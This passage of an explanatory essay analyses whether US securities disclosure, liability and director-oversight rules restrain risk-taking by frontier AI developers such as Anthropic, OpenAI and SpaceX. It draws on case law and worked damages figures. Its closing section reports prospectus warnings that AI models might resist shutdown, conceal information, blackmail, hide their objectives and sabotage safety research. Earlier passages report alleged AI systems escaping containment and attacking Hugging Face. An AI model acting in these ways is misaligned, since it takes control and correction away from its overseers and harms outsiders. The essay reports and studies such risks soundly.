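# Whether corporate disclosure and liability rules constrain risk-taking in frontier AI development

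## The rules, and what it would mean for them to constrain a developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, two bodies of law that predate modern AI by decades apply to these companies much as they apply to carmakers or banks. Corporate disclosure rules require a company that sells shares to the public to describe its business and risks truthfully and to have an outside auditor check its accounts. Liability rules let people sue a company that has injured them. Both matter for AI safety because most of the leading American developers have listed on a stock exchange or plan to, and because much of the harm their models could do would fall on people who own no shares in the companies. It is unclear whether these rules lead developers to take fewer risks with other people's safety or mainly change what developers say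 about the risks.

### Three duties and who enforces them

The first duty is to tell investors the truth about material facts, meaning facts important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh them in deciding whether to buy or sell. Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it files a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share offerings. The prospectus includes a risk factors section, which lists what could make the investment lose value. The company then files annual and quarterly reports for as long as its shares trade.

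The two main rules are Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 and Rule 10b-5. Section 11 lets people who bought the shares sue the company over a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus), without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Rule 10b-5 covers false statements made anywhere, including in a blog post or on a conference stage, if they are connected with the purchase or sale of securities, but the plaintiff must prove intent or recklessness. Investors bring most of these cases, though the SEC can bring its own, and federal prosecutors can charge deliberate fraud.

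Rule 10b-5 is why a developer's safety claims, its public statements about how dangerous its models are or how it controls the danger, can have legal weight. On the day Anthropic's shares began to trade, for example, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would train and release new models no faster than it could satisfy itself of their safety, "taking as long as is necessary", according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Whether an investor could sue over such a promise depends on the courts' tests for vague or forward-looking statements.

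Disclosure liability, the liability to investors for a misleading statement or omission, does not restrict how dangerous a business can be. The SEC does not judge whether a business is too dangerous to run, and it does not vouch for the prospectus. The cover of the prospectus that the rocket and AI company SpaceX filed in June 2026, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed on the adequacy or accuracy of this prospectus". Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) describes the underlying idea as disclosing the terms and the consequences and then letting investors decide whether to buy. So a company that accurately tells investors its product might injure thousands of strangers has done what disclosure law requires of it. The strangers have no claim under these rules, and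 investors who win recover losses on their shares.

The second duty is to pay for harm, and the injured people themselves can sue to enforce it. Most of this law is state law. A company is typically liable if it failed to take reasonable care, or sold a defective product, and the failure or defect caused the injury. State attorneys general can also sue under state statutes. California's did so on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had failed to contain experimental AI systems that in July attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI disputes the allegations (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). A company's liability for harm is the same whether or not its shares are publicly traded.

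In principle, the duty to compensate outsiders for harm comes closest to addressing the problem, because it makes the developer pay for their losses. But the threat of having to pay deters a company less than it should if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. Shareholders also lose at most what they invested. These limits are unlikely to matter for a hacked database, but they are a serious concern for the disasters that AI developers themselves describe.

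The third duty belongs to directors. Under the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and must then attend to what it reports. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision. Shareholders enforce it through derivative suits, which they bring against directors on the company's behalf, with any money recovered going to the company. Plaintiffs have to show something close to bad faith, so a board that received warnings, discussed them and then made a poor decision is usually safe. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so the public benefits only where a danger to outsiders is also a danger to the business.

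### Which developers the public-company rules cover

Three of the large developers have long been subject to these rules. Microsoft listed in 1986, Google (now part of Alphabet) in 2004 and Facebook (now Meta) in 2012. AI is a new risk for them to cover in reports they already file.

SpaceX became a frontier developer on 2 February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models. Its shares began trading on 12 June, and at that day's closing price it ranked below Alphabet and Microsoft and above Meta among the world's most valuable listed companies (Avcioglu, 2026, *SpaceX closes 1st trading day up 19%, market cap tops $2.1T*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June and began trading on 19 November, after the largest share offering on record. The Paypers (2026) called Anthropic the first frontier AI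 company to list, which is true only if Alphabet and SpaceX are excluded because they also have other businesses.

A rule can cover a developer and still be hard to enforce, as SpaceX shows. It is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's oversight duty does not govern its board. Texas law presumes that its directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder has to rebut that presumption and then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A board's mere failure to set up reporting on AI risk probably would not meet that standard. Bringing the case requires about 3% of the company's stock, which Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* values at roughly $53 billion. Musk controls about 82% of the votes.

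SpaceX's bylaws also narrow the first duty. They send shareholder disputes, including claims under federal securities law, to a Texas business court, with arbitration as the fallback if another court refuses to transfer a case there. They also bar class actions in every forum, so investors with small losses cannot share one lawsuit. The company warned buyers that for smaller claims the added cost of suing could exceed any recovery. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026), from a law firm that advises companies on such clauses, says the class-action ban may have more practical effect than the arbitration clause.

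Until September 2025, the SEC could hold up a share offering if the company required shareholders to arbitrate their claims. That month the agency announced that it would no longer do so and left the validity of such clauses to the courts. Nobody yet knows how they will rule. SpaceX concedes that its position on moving federal claims into a state court is untested. Delaware had amended its statute a few months earlier, and lawyers disagree about the result. Consumer Finance Monitor reads Delaware law as forbidding arbitration of disputes over a company's internal affairs, while Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) argues that the law allows arbitration of federal securities claims. None of this binds the SEC or outsiders injured by a SpaceX model. But private investors bring most disclosure cases,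 and if SpaceX's bylaws hold up, it will face much less pressure from such suits than Alphabet does under the same federal rules.

OpenAI remains private. It announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential S-1, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), but then postponed the listing. By early December it was preparing to go public in 2027. Section 11 does not yet apply to OpenAI, because liability under it begins only when a registration statement takes effect. Rule 10b-5 already applies because OpenAI sells shares to private investors, and harm liability applies too.

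OpenAI's stated reason for delaying its public listing weighs against the idea that listing makes a developer more careful. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called September 2026 "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the industry's safety troubles, and said the company needed room for decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. In November he added that some things are easier to manage in a private company. His explanation should be discounted somewhat, because markets were choppy, SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled, and a chief executive who postpones an offering has good reason to prefer a flattering explanation.

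OpenAI's later message to its own staff is harder to discount. In a memo of 3 December, its president, Greg Brockman, made near-term revenue the company's main measure of success and told employees to plan around six months instead of two years. He tied the change to the "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics" that a public company faces, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. In the same memo, he urged staff to resist any pressures that get in the way of the mission, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, and promised to keep safety and security in everything the company does. Even so, the memo is direct evidence that going public brings pressure for quick results along with the legal duties. The net effect of the rules on safety could therefore be positive or negative.

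### What would count as constraint

The rules would have to restrain competitive risk-taking, in which a developer cuts tests, safeguards or waiting time because a rival may get ahead, and part of the risk falls on outsiders. In a hypothetical case, a developer has announced a release for Tuesday, but its testers need three more weeks to find out whether the new model will break into other companies' computers when a user asks it to. A competitor is about to launch, so the managers keep the date. The developer keeps its customers if the model turns out to be harmless, but if it doesn't, the owners of the hacked computers bear much of the loss. Altman described this kind of pressure in November when he called "the race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing.

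Suppose a developer's managers must decide whether to release a model now or wait three weeks for a safety test to finish. Harm liability gives them a reason to wait if they expect victims to trace the damage, prove it and collect. The oversight duty gives directors a reason to make sure they hear about the unfinished test, though it leaves them fairly free to release anyway. Disclosure liability matters if the company has told investors that it completes all safety tests before release. The managers can then either wait, which makes the statement true, or remove the statement.

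That second option is why one has to be careful about the word "constrain". Four different things could pass for it:

- The developer changes its words. It adds risk factors, softens a promise or stops making one.
- It spends more on safeguards, such as testers, security staff or monitoring.
- It delays or cancels a model.
- Its models do less harm, or less serious harm.

Only the last three are changes in risk-taking. New wording may lead to one of them, for instance if customers read the warning and demand better controls, but it may just as easily change nothing in the laboratory.

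Even the other three need some care. After the Hugging Face attack OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to security work, Brockman said, around August 2026. That is a real cost and a real change. It is much less clear that a legal rule produced it. OpenAI was private, and California sued three months later. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part, but so may embarrassment, worried customers or the plain discovery that the old controls had failed. Delays are ambiguous in a similar way, because a model held back for want of computing power looks from outside like one held back for safety. (Postponing a share offering, as OpenAI did, delays no model at all.)

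A drop in harms would be the best evidence that the rules constrain developers, but for the worst harms this evidence is nearly impossible to get. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and stricter rules would cut this tenfold, to 0.2%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 90% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. An observer who saw five such years could therefore infer almost nothing about whether the rules had reduced the risk.

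The evidence has to come from several places, most of them outside AI. Court rulings establish which statements can cost a company money, but they seldom show what its engineers did afterwards. Company filings record what a company said, and are useful mainly when someone can compare them with what it did. Economic models identify the conditions under which a liable company would take more care, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions, such as whether the company could pay damages.

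Field experiments, in which researchers assign a rule to some firms at random and compare them with the rest, are the best way to establish cause and effect, but they are rare. Researchers more often use natural experiments, which compare firms affected by a rule change with similar firms that were not. These can directly measure the effect on injuries or pollution, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, but they come from industries where harm is frequent enough to count. Case histories of disasters at companies such as Boeing can trace how people in a firm passed on a warning or failed to. Because these histories cover firms where something went badly wrong, they cannot show how often the same rules prevented accidents elsewhere.

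The conduct of AI developers is the most relevant evidence, but also the most limited. There are only a few such companies, and in 2026 they faced lawsuits, hacking incidents and political pressure at the same time. By early December, Anthropic had been publicly traded for barely two weeks.

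## Court rulings: when a safety claim can ground an investor lawsuit

An investor seeking damages from a developer over a safety claim must show that the company made a statement of fact that was material and misleading at the time. The case also depends on the company's state of mind and the investor's loss, and the requirements on both are much easier for the investor to meet under Section 11 than under Rule 10b-5.

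| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, as it stood on the day it took effect | Any statement connected with buying or selling a security |
| Misleading | A false statement, a half-truth, or silence about a fact that SEC rules require | A false statement or a half-truth |
| Material | Would a reasonable investor weigh it? | The same test |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company; directors and banks have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care | Intent or recklessness |
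| Reliance | The investor usually need not prove it | Required, though courts presume it when shares trade in an efficient market |
| Loss | A formula in the statute; the company must prove that something else caused the fall | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused the fall |

The defence for directors and banks also leads outsiders to check a developer's safety claims before an offering. The banks may have to pay if a claim in the prospectus is false and they never checked it, so their lawyers question the company about its claims. For a few months, the developer has to show them some evidence for what it says about its testing. But the lawyers are checking whether the prospectus is accurate, so the company can satisfy them by deleting a claim instead of supporting it.

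Materiality depends on what matters to investors. For an event that may or may not happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh how likely it is against how much it would affect the company. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion knows of a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and that the accident would halve the company's value. The expected loss to shareholders is 0.5% of that value, or $7.5 billion, and lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether investors would care. Injuries to outsiders count only if they would cost the company money or customers. A near miss that alarmed the engineers but threatened no revenue might not be material at all. (Some state laws on false AI safety statements don't depend on investors in this way.)

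Many Rule 10b-5 cases fail because investors can't establish the defendant's state of mind. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint must contain specific facts that support a strong inference of intent or recklessness, and investors normally can't demand internal documents until the judge has accepted the complaint. In practice, they therefore depend on journalists, former employees and regulators for evidence of what managers knew. This is a serious obstacle for anyone suing an AI developer, since the best evidence that a test was skipped is likely to be in the company's internal messages.

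The SEC has enforced Rule 10b-5 over private shares, the kind that OpenAI sells. In 2018 it accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of raising more than $700 million from investors by exaggerating what its machines could do. If OpenAI made a false safety claim in a funding round, investors who sued would have to prove that they relied on it, because private shares have no public market price that would reflect the claim.

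### Praise, forecasts and opinions

Courts dismiss many claims because the company's statements were puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, investors argued that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the suit and described the code as inherently aspirational.

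A company can lose this protection if it backs its self-praise with measurable facts. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety came first and cited its low rate of lost-time injuries. After an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 workers in 2010, investors sued, alleging that the injury figures were wrong, and a federal court in West Virginia let the suit proceed.

Under the 1995 act, a listed company is not liable to private investors for a forecast or other forward-looking statement if it included meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. This protected Tesla after it missed its target of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Investors said the company had claimed to be on track while production was in chaos, but the Ninth Circuit treated the target as "unquestionably" forward-looking and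 found the warnings adequate, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Model 3 production fraud lawsuit dumped appeals court*.

The protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, or statements by companies that do not yet file reports with the SEC. It therefore did not cover forecasts in the SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses, and it does not cover OpenAI's forecasts to private investors. An older, judge-made doctrine gives companies some protection if they put specific warnings beside a forecast, but it is less reliable.

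The main ruling on statements of opinion is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes and stated in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later alleged that some of the payments under those contracts were kickbacks. Investors sued under Section 11, arguing that the company's sincerity did not matter because Section 11 does not require proof of intent.

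The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can still ground a claim if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads by leaving out something important about how the company reached it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An investor would assume that the company had looked into the question.

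An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it said "we believe this model is safe to release" when nobody had run the relevant test. Internal disagreement alone is probably not enough to support a lawsuit. The Court said that a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues had approved the practice. By that logic, a developer could leave out a lone objection from its safety team, but its legal position would be much weaker if the head of testing had objected in writing and managers had overruled her for commercial reasons.

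### Silence, and risks that have already happened

A developer that says nothing about its testing is hard to sue under Rule 10b-5(b), because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate that rule. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that new international shipping rules would largely push off the market from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rules in its filings. When it disclosed in 2018 that customers were giving up storage contracts, its shares fell about 41%.

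Investors argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to report the known trend. The justices held unanimously that, even if they had, the provision of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. A half-truth is a statement that leaves out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. A developer tells one if it announces that it tested whether a model would help with biological weapons but omits that the model failed. If it never mentions the test, investors have no claim under that provision.

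The Court noted that Section 11 is stricter because it expressly covers omitting a required fact. SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. A developer that leaves a grave known danger out of its prospectus could therefore be liable under Section 11, even though it can stay silent about that danger in a blog post.

The Ninth Circuit has ruled twice on companies that warned something *could* happen when it already had, a kind of half-truth that AI developers are especially likely to tell. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data. Staff warned executives in a memo that disclosing the flaw would bring regulatory scrutiny. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed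 the flaw that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors' claims over those reports proceed, because a reader would have taken the risk to be hypothetical. The memo also supported their allegations about the company's state of mind. The court dismissed the claims about Alphabet's general commitments to privacy because those commitments were too vague. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

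The Ninth Circuit went further in a 2023 ruling on Facebook. Facebook had warned in its annual report that outsiders might obtain user data improperly and that this could hurt its business, but it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. The court held that the warning could still be misleading because the improper access had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it.

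The question therefore remains open nationally. In an unpublished 2015 ruling on the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors are unlikely to infer anything about the present from a warning about the future. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies.

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would risk liability under that rule if a future prospectus said only that its systems "could" escape its controls. These two rulings are also the most likely to affect what happens inside a developer. Each quarter, the lawyers who draft the risk factors need someone in the laboratory to tell them whether any of the listed dangers has occurred. Directors have a similar reason to want such reports because of their oversight duty. It is harder for a product team to hide an incident once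 the legal department knows about it, although the rulings do not require the company to fix the problem.

### Two close precedents: SolarWinds and Tesla

No court has yet ruled in an investor suit over a frontier developer's claims about testing or controlling its models. The SolarWinds case is probably the closest match. SolarWinds, which makes network management software, disclosed in 2020 that hackers had tampered with one of its products to get into its customers' systems. For years it had posted a "Security Statement" on its website that described its password rules, limits on access to sensitive systems and other practices. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in 2023. It alleged that staff had repeatedly reported that the company's practices did not match the statement, and that one server had the password "solarwinds123".

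In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and let only the claims about the company's Security Statement go ahead (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). SolarWinds had written the page mainly for customers, but investors could read it too, and it made checkable claims about passwords and access that internal reports allegedly contradicted. Engelmayer treated the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases about its commitment to security as puffery, and found the cybersecurity warning in its risk factors adequate.

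Like the Security Statement, a developer's safety framework or its report on a new model is a technical document on a public website, written largely for readers other than investors and full of specific claims about internal practice. If Engelmayer's reasoning holds, a developer can't defend itself by saying that it never meant the document for shareholders.

His ruling is limited as a precedent. It came before any trial, so he had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, and other judges need not follow it. Investors would also have to prove reliance and loss, which the SEC does not. The SEC never had to prove its allegations, because it dropped the case. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle, according to Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*, but in November the agency dropped the case permanently. The SEC's notice,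 *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), gives no reason beyond "the exercise of its discretion" and adds that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. Private plaintiffs can recover money on this kind of claim. Investors had brought their own suit in Texas over the same web page, which survived a motion to dismiss in 2022 and settled for $26 million.

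In September 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, an investor lawsuit over self-driving safety. The investors alleged that Tesla and Elon Musk had promised technology that would soon drive more safely than people, while the real product was "plagued with safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2024). The judge found most of the challenged statements protected as forecasts, too general, or not false when made (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed*, 2024).

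On appeal, the investors relied on statements from 2019 to 2023 about the technology's safety, its capability and its timeline. Three judges affirmed the dismissal in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), which takes its name from the pension funds that led the case. They read each group of statements narrowly:

- Tesla had said that drivers must stay fully attentive, so in the judges' view Musk had claimed only that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it. Evidence that drivers often had to intervene did not make that false.
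- "Capable of zero intervention drives" did not mean that the cars had reached full autonomy, especially as Musk had said that he still intervened himself.
- At least four of the eight timeline statements were clearly opinions. Under *Omnicare* the investors had to show that Musk didn't believe them, or that he had misled people about their basis, and they had shown neither.

The judges also found no strong inference of recklessness. Musk had said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but the investors couldn't connect that involvement to anything specific he had learned. The accounts of unnamed former employees were too vague. He had sold a large part of his available shares, but he did so after the corrective news came out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. Tesla's repeated warnings that development might go more slowly than planned counted in its favour. The court refused to rehear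 the case, as Mealey's reported in January in *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

The judges in the Tesla case found that the investors had not pleaded enough for their lawsuit to proceed, not that the technology was safe. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it fits other recent decisions. In a 2025 case over a company's advertising slogan, the Ninth Circuit again read the words in context and found the investors' allegations too weak on both falsity and state of mind, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Deems Company's Snappy Slogan Inadequate Support for Securities Fraud* (2025).

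The SolarWinds and Tesla cases suggest that a developer is easier to sue if it publishes detailed safety procedures and keeps careful internal records of its failures, which gives developers an incentive to avoid both. SolarWinds got into trouble because it had described its practices precisely and its staff had written down that the description was wrong. Musk made far bolder claims, but he mixed them with caveats and predictions, and nobody could produce a document showing that he knew they were wrong.

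### Five ways to word one claim

Suppose a listed developer released its latest model with one hacking test unfinished. Its managers also know that an earlier round of tests missed a dangerous ability in another model. The company could describe its testing to investors in any of these ways, which run from the least exposed to the most:

1. **"Safety is our priority."** A court would almost certainly call this puffery. The unfinished test doesn't contradict it in any way that a judge could check.
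2. **"We plan to test every model before release."** This is about the future, so a listed company has the statutory protection if it adds meaningful warnings. Without them, investors would have to prove that the speaker already knew that the plan was a fiction. The same sentence in a first prospectus would be riskier.
3. **"We believe our testing is adequate."** Under *Omnicare* this is safe if managers believe it and have a reasonable basis for it. The unfinished test gives investors an argument that they had no such basis, particularly if the testers had asked for more time.
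4. **"Our tests could miss a dangerous ability."** This sounds like the most candid sentence in the list. But the tests have already missed one, so under the Alphabet and Facebook rulings it may mislead. Had the tests never failed, this wording would be about as safe as the first.
5. **"We test every model before release."** This is a present fact about company practice, like the claims in the Security Statement, and release records could prove it false.

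Even with the fifth wording, the company could argue that it did test the latest model, just not completely. The Tesla judges read statements narrowly, which suggests that this defense might work. The wording "We complete every planned safety test before release" would rule it out. Investors would still have to show that the claim was material and, under Rule 10b-5, that managers knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was, and that the truth caused a loss when it came out.

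On Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised that the company would release models no faster than it could satisfy itself of their safety. This promise falls somewhere between the second and third wordings. It concerns future conduct, and the standard is the company's own satisfaction. An investor would have to show that Amodei never meant it, or that Anthropic had no real process for satisfying itself. The statutory protection for forecasts might not apply, because it excludes statements made "in connection with" an initial public offering, though lawyers could argue about whether this promise was.

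A developer can switch from the fifth wording on the list to the first without changing its laboratory work. The only thing that might deter it is that customers, governments or its own staff want the specific promise.

### How large a Section 11 claim could get

Anthropic's offering gives realistic figures for a worked example. The company sold 956,351,354 shares and existing holders sold another 23,648,646, all at $83, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. That makes exactly 980 million. Imagine that the registration statement contained a material false safety claim (nobody has established that it did) and that the shares were worth $60 when investors sued. For buyers who still hold their shares, Section 11 sets damages at the price paid, up to the offering price, minus the value on the day of the suit:

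980 million × ($83 − $60) = $22.54 billion

The maximum is about 28% of what buyers paid in the offering. It would rise by $3.4 billion if the banks fully used their option on up to 147 million more shares. Someone who bought later at $100 would still measure the loss from the $83 offering price, and someone who bought at $70 could claim only $10 a share.

The actual sum would probably be far lower, first because buyers would have to trace their shares to the offering. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that a buyer can sue under Section 11 only over shares issued under the faulty registration statement. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for some months after an offering, so during that time nearly every share on the market comes from the offering. Once insiders can sell, the shares mix, and a person who buys on the open market has no practical way to show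 which kind she got. Business Today's valuation figures imply roughly 18 billion Anthropic shares in total, so the 980 million would be about one in eighteen. In a 2005 case against pcOrder.com, a software company, the Fifth Circuit refused to accept statistical probability as proof, even for buyers whose shares had very probably come from the offering.

If holders of only 400 million shares could trace them, the ceiling would drop to 400 million × $23, or $9.2 billion.

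The company can then avoid paying for any part of the fall that it proves had another cause. If it shows that $15 of the $23 came from a general slump in AI shares, leaving $8 for the news about the false claim, damages drop to 400 million × $8, or $3.2 billion, about a seventh of the original figure. The tracing and causation numbers here are invented, but both adjustments always lower the damages. The burden of proof helps investors somewhat, because doubt about what caused the fall counts against the company.

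A Rule 10b-5 suit could involve more money because it can include everyone who bought at an inflated price. If a false claim inflated the price by the same $8 and buyers of 2 billion shares held them until the truth came out, they would lose $16 billion. They would have to prove intent or recklessness to recover any of it.

Under both rules, investors' damages depend on the share price. An accident that injures thousands of people produces no damages if it doesn't affect the share price, while a harmless episode that alarms investors might produce billions. The size of a developer's potential liability to investors is therefore a poor guide to which risks to outsiders it should reduce first.

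### Arbitration, and what the SEC changed

Even the reduced figures depend on investors being able to sue together. That became less certain in September 2025, when the SEC stopped delaying offerings over arbitration clauses. The commissioners voted 3–1 for the change, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025), and the SEC's policy statement, *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025), took effect two days later.

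The SEC had long opposed mandatory arbitration of investor claims. The Securities Act of 1933 forbids companies from making investors waive its protections, and the SEC's earlier position was based on the view that mandatory arbitration was such a waiver, according to Covington's *The SEC's Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025). Mondaq's *SEC Changes Course on Mandatory Issuer-Investor Arbitration Clauses* recounts that the private equity firm Carlyle had to remove an arbitration clause from its planned listing, and that the SEC continued to press other companies to remove theirs.

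The commission now reasons that the securities statutes do not override the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes arbitration agreements generally enforceable. According to the text quoted in Fenwick's *SEC Weighs in on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*, its staff will check whether a company has adequately disclosed its arbitration clause, not whether the clause is good for investors. Gibson Dunn, in *SEC Changes Staff's Role in Processing Registration Statements Containing Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*, interprets this as the agency giving up its role as gatekeeper without endorsing the clauses. The policy did not change Section 11 or Rule 10b-5, so false safety claims are as unlawful as before.

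A clause that bars class actions changes who would find it worthwhile to sue. In the example above, a person with 100 shares has lost $2,300, far less than the fee for an expert on share prices. A pension fund with 5 million shares has lost $115 million and can afford to bring a case alone. A class action would include the small holder's claim along with the fund's, but without one the small holder probably won't sue. The Supreme Court accepted that outcome in an antitrust case, *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), which Simpson Thacher (2025) cite in their advice on the new policy. The Court enforced a ban on class arbitration even though proving one merchant's claim would have cost more than the merchant could win.

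Nine months later, SpaceX used this opening for its arbitration fallback and its ban on class actions. It is unclear whether Anthropic has such a clause. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and the state's amended statute requires companies that restrict where shareholders can bring claims of this kind to allow those claims in at least one Delaware court. Simpson Thacher advised companies considering arbitration clauses to weigh whether the clauses would be enforceable under state law and the likelihood of further federal litigation over the ban on waivers.

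Arbitration is usually private. Lawyers can tell risky wording from safe wording largely because judges publish their reasoning. If AI developers move investor disputes over safety claims into arbitration, there will be few published rulings on those claims.

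## Company filings: what AI developers have told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is the fullest account of AI danger that a frontier developer has given investors. Anthropic's lawyers drafted it knowing that Section 11 would apply. The Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Boston 25 News). Anthropic amended the prospectus before selling any shares, and the risk section had grown to 97 pages by the night the shares were priced (*97 Pages Of Doom*, NDTV Profit).

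### What Anthropic warned about

Most news reports led with Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or let it operate with little supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that some people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that models might resist shutdown, conceal information or engage in "behavior resembling blackmail".

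News reports differ on whether Anthropic described that last group of behaviours as something its models had already done or might do in future. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* read the passage as a warning about more advanced systems. Three weeks later, after Anthropic had amended the document, NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's models had already done these things in tests. The difference could matter in court because the Ninth Circuit has ruled on cases in which companies called a risk hypothetical after it had occurred.

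Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend, "may decline as a result". It described the decision to release a model as a judgement call and did not guarantee that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

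Anthropic's models now write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. These flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to the filing, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warned that AI-led research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

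Anthropic also lists falling behind as a danger. In its revised prospectus, it says its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: 9 things investors must examine before betting on Claude maker*. It also warns that competitive pressure could pull it away from its mission, as the Greek business site Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports. These passages describe the pressure behind competitive risk-taking quite well, but a company listing its risk factors does not have to say what it would do if it had to choose between moving too fast and falling behind.

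Anthropic said that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would then depend on what the company could pay. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its own share sales in the offering raised about $79.4 billion before fees. In principle, it could pay in full for a $20 billion disaster without insurance. A $1 trillion disaster would exceed its funds several times over, leaving it judgment-proof. By the end of September, Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, so in a bankruptcy the victims might have to share the money with its suppliers.

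Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). The concern is realistic, since people suing AI developers already quote executives' warnings. Telling investors about a danger helps protect Anthropic against their claims, but it can also help an injured outsider prove that the company foresaw the danger. A developer therefore has legal reasons both to disclose a danger and to keep quiet about it. The pressure to warn is probably stronger during a share offering, which creates a large and immediate exposure to investors' claims. A private company that isn't raising money has more reason to keep quiet.

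### Other filings

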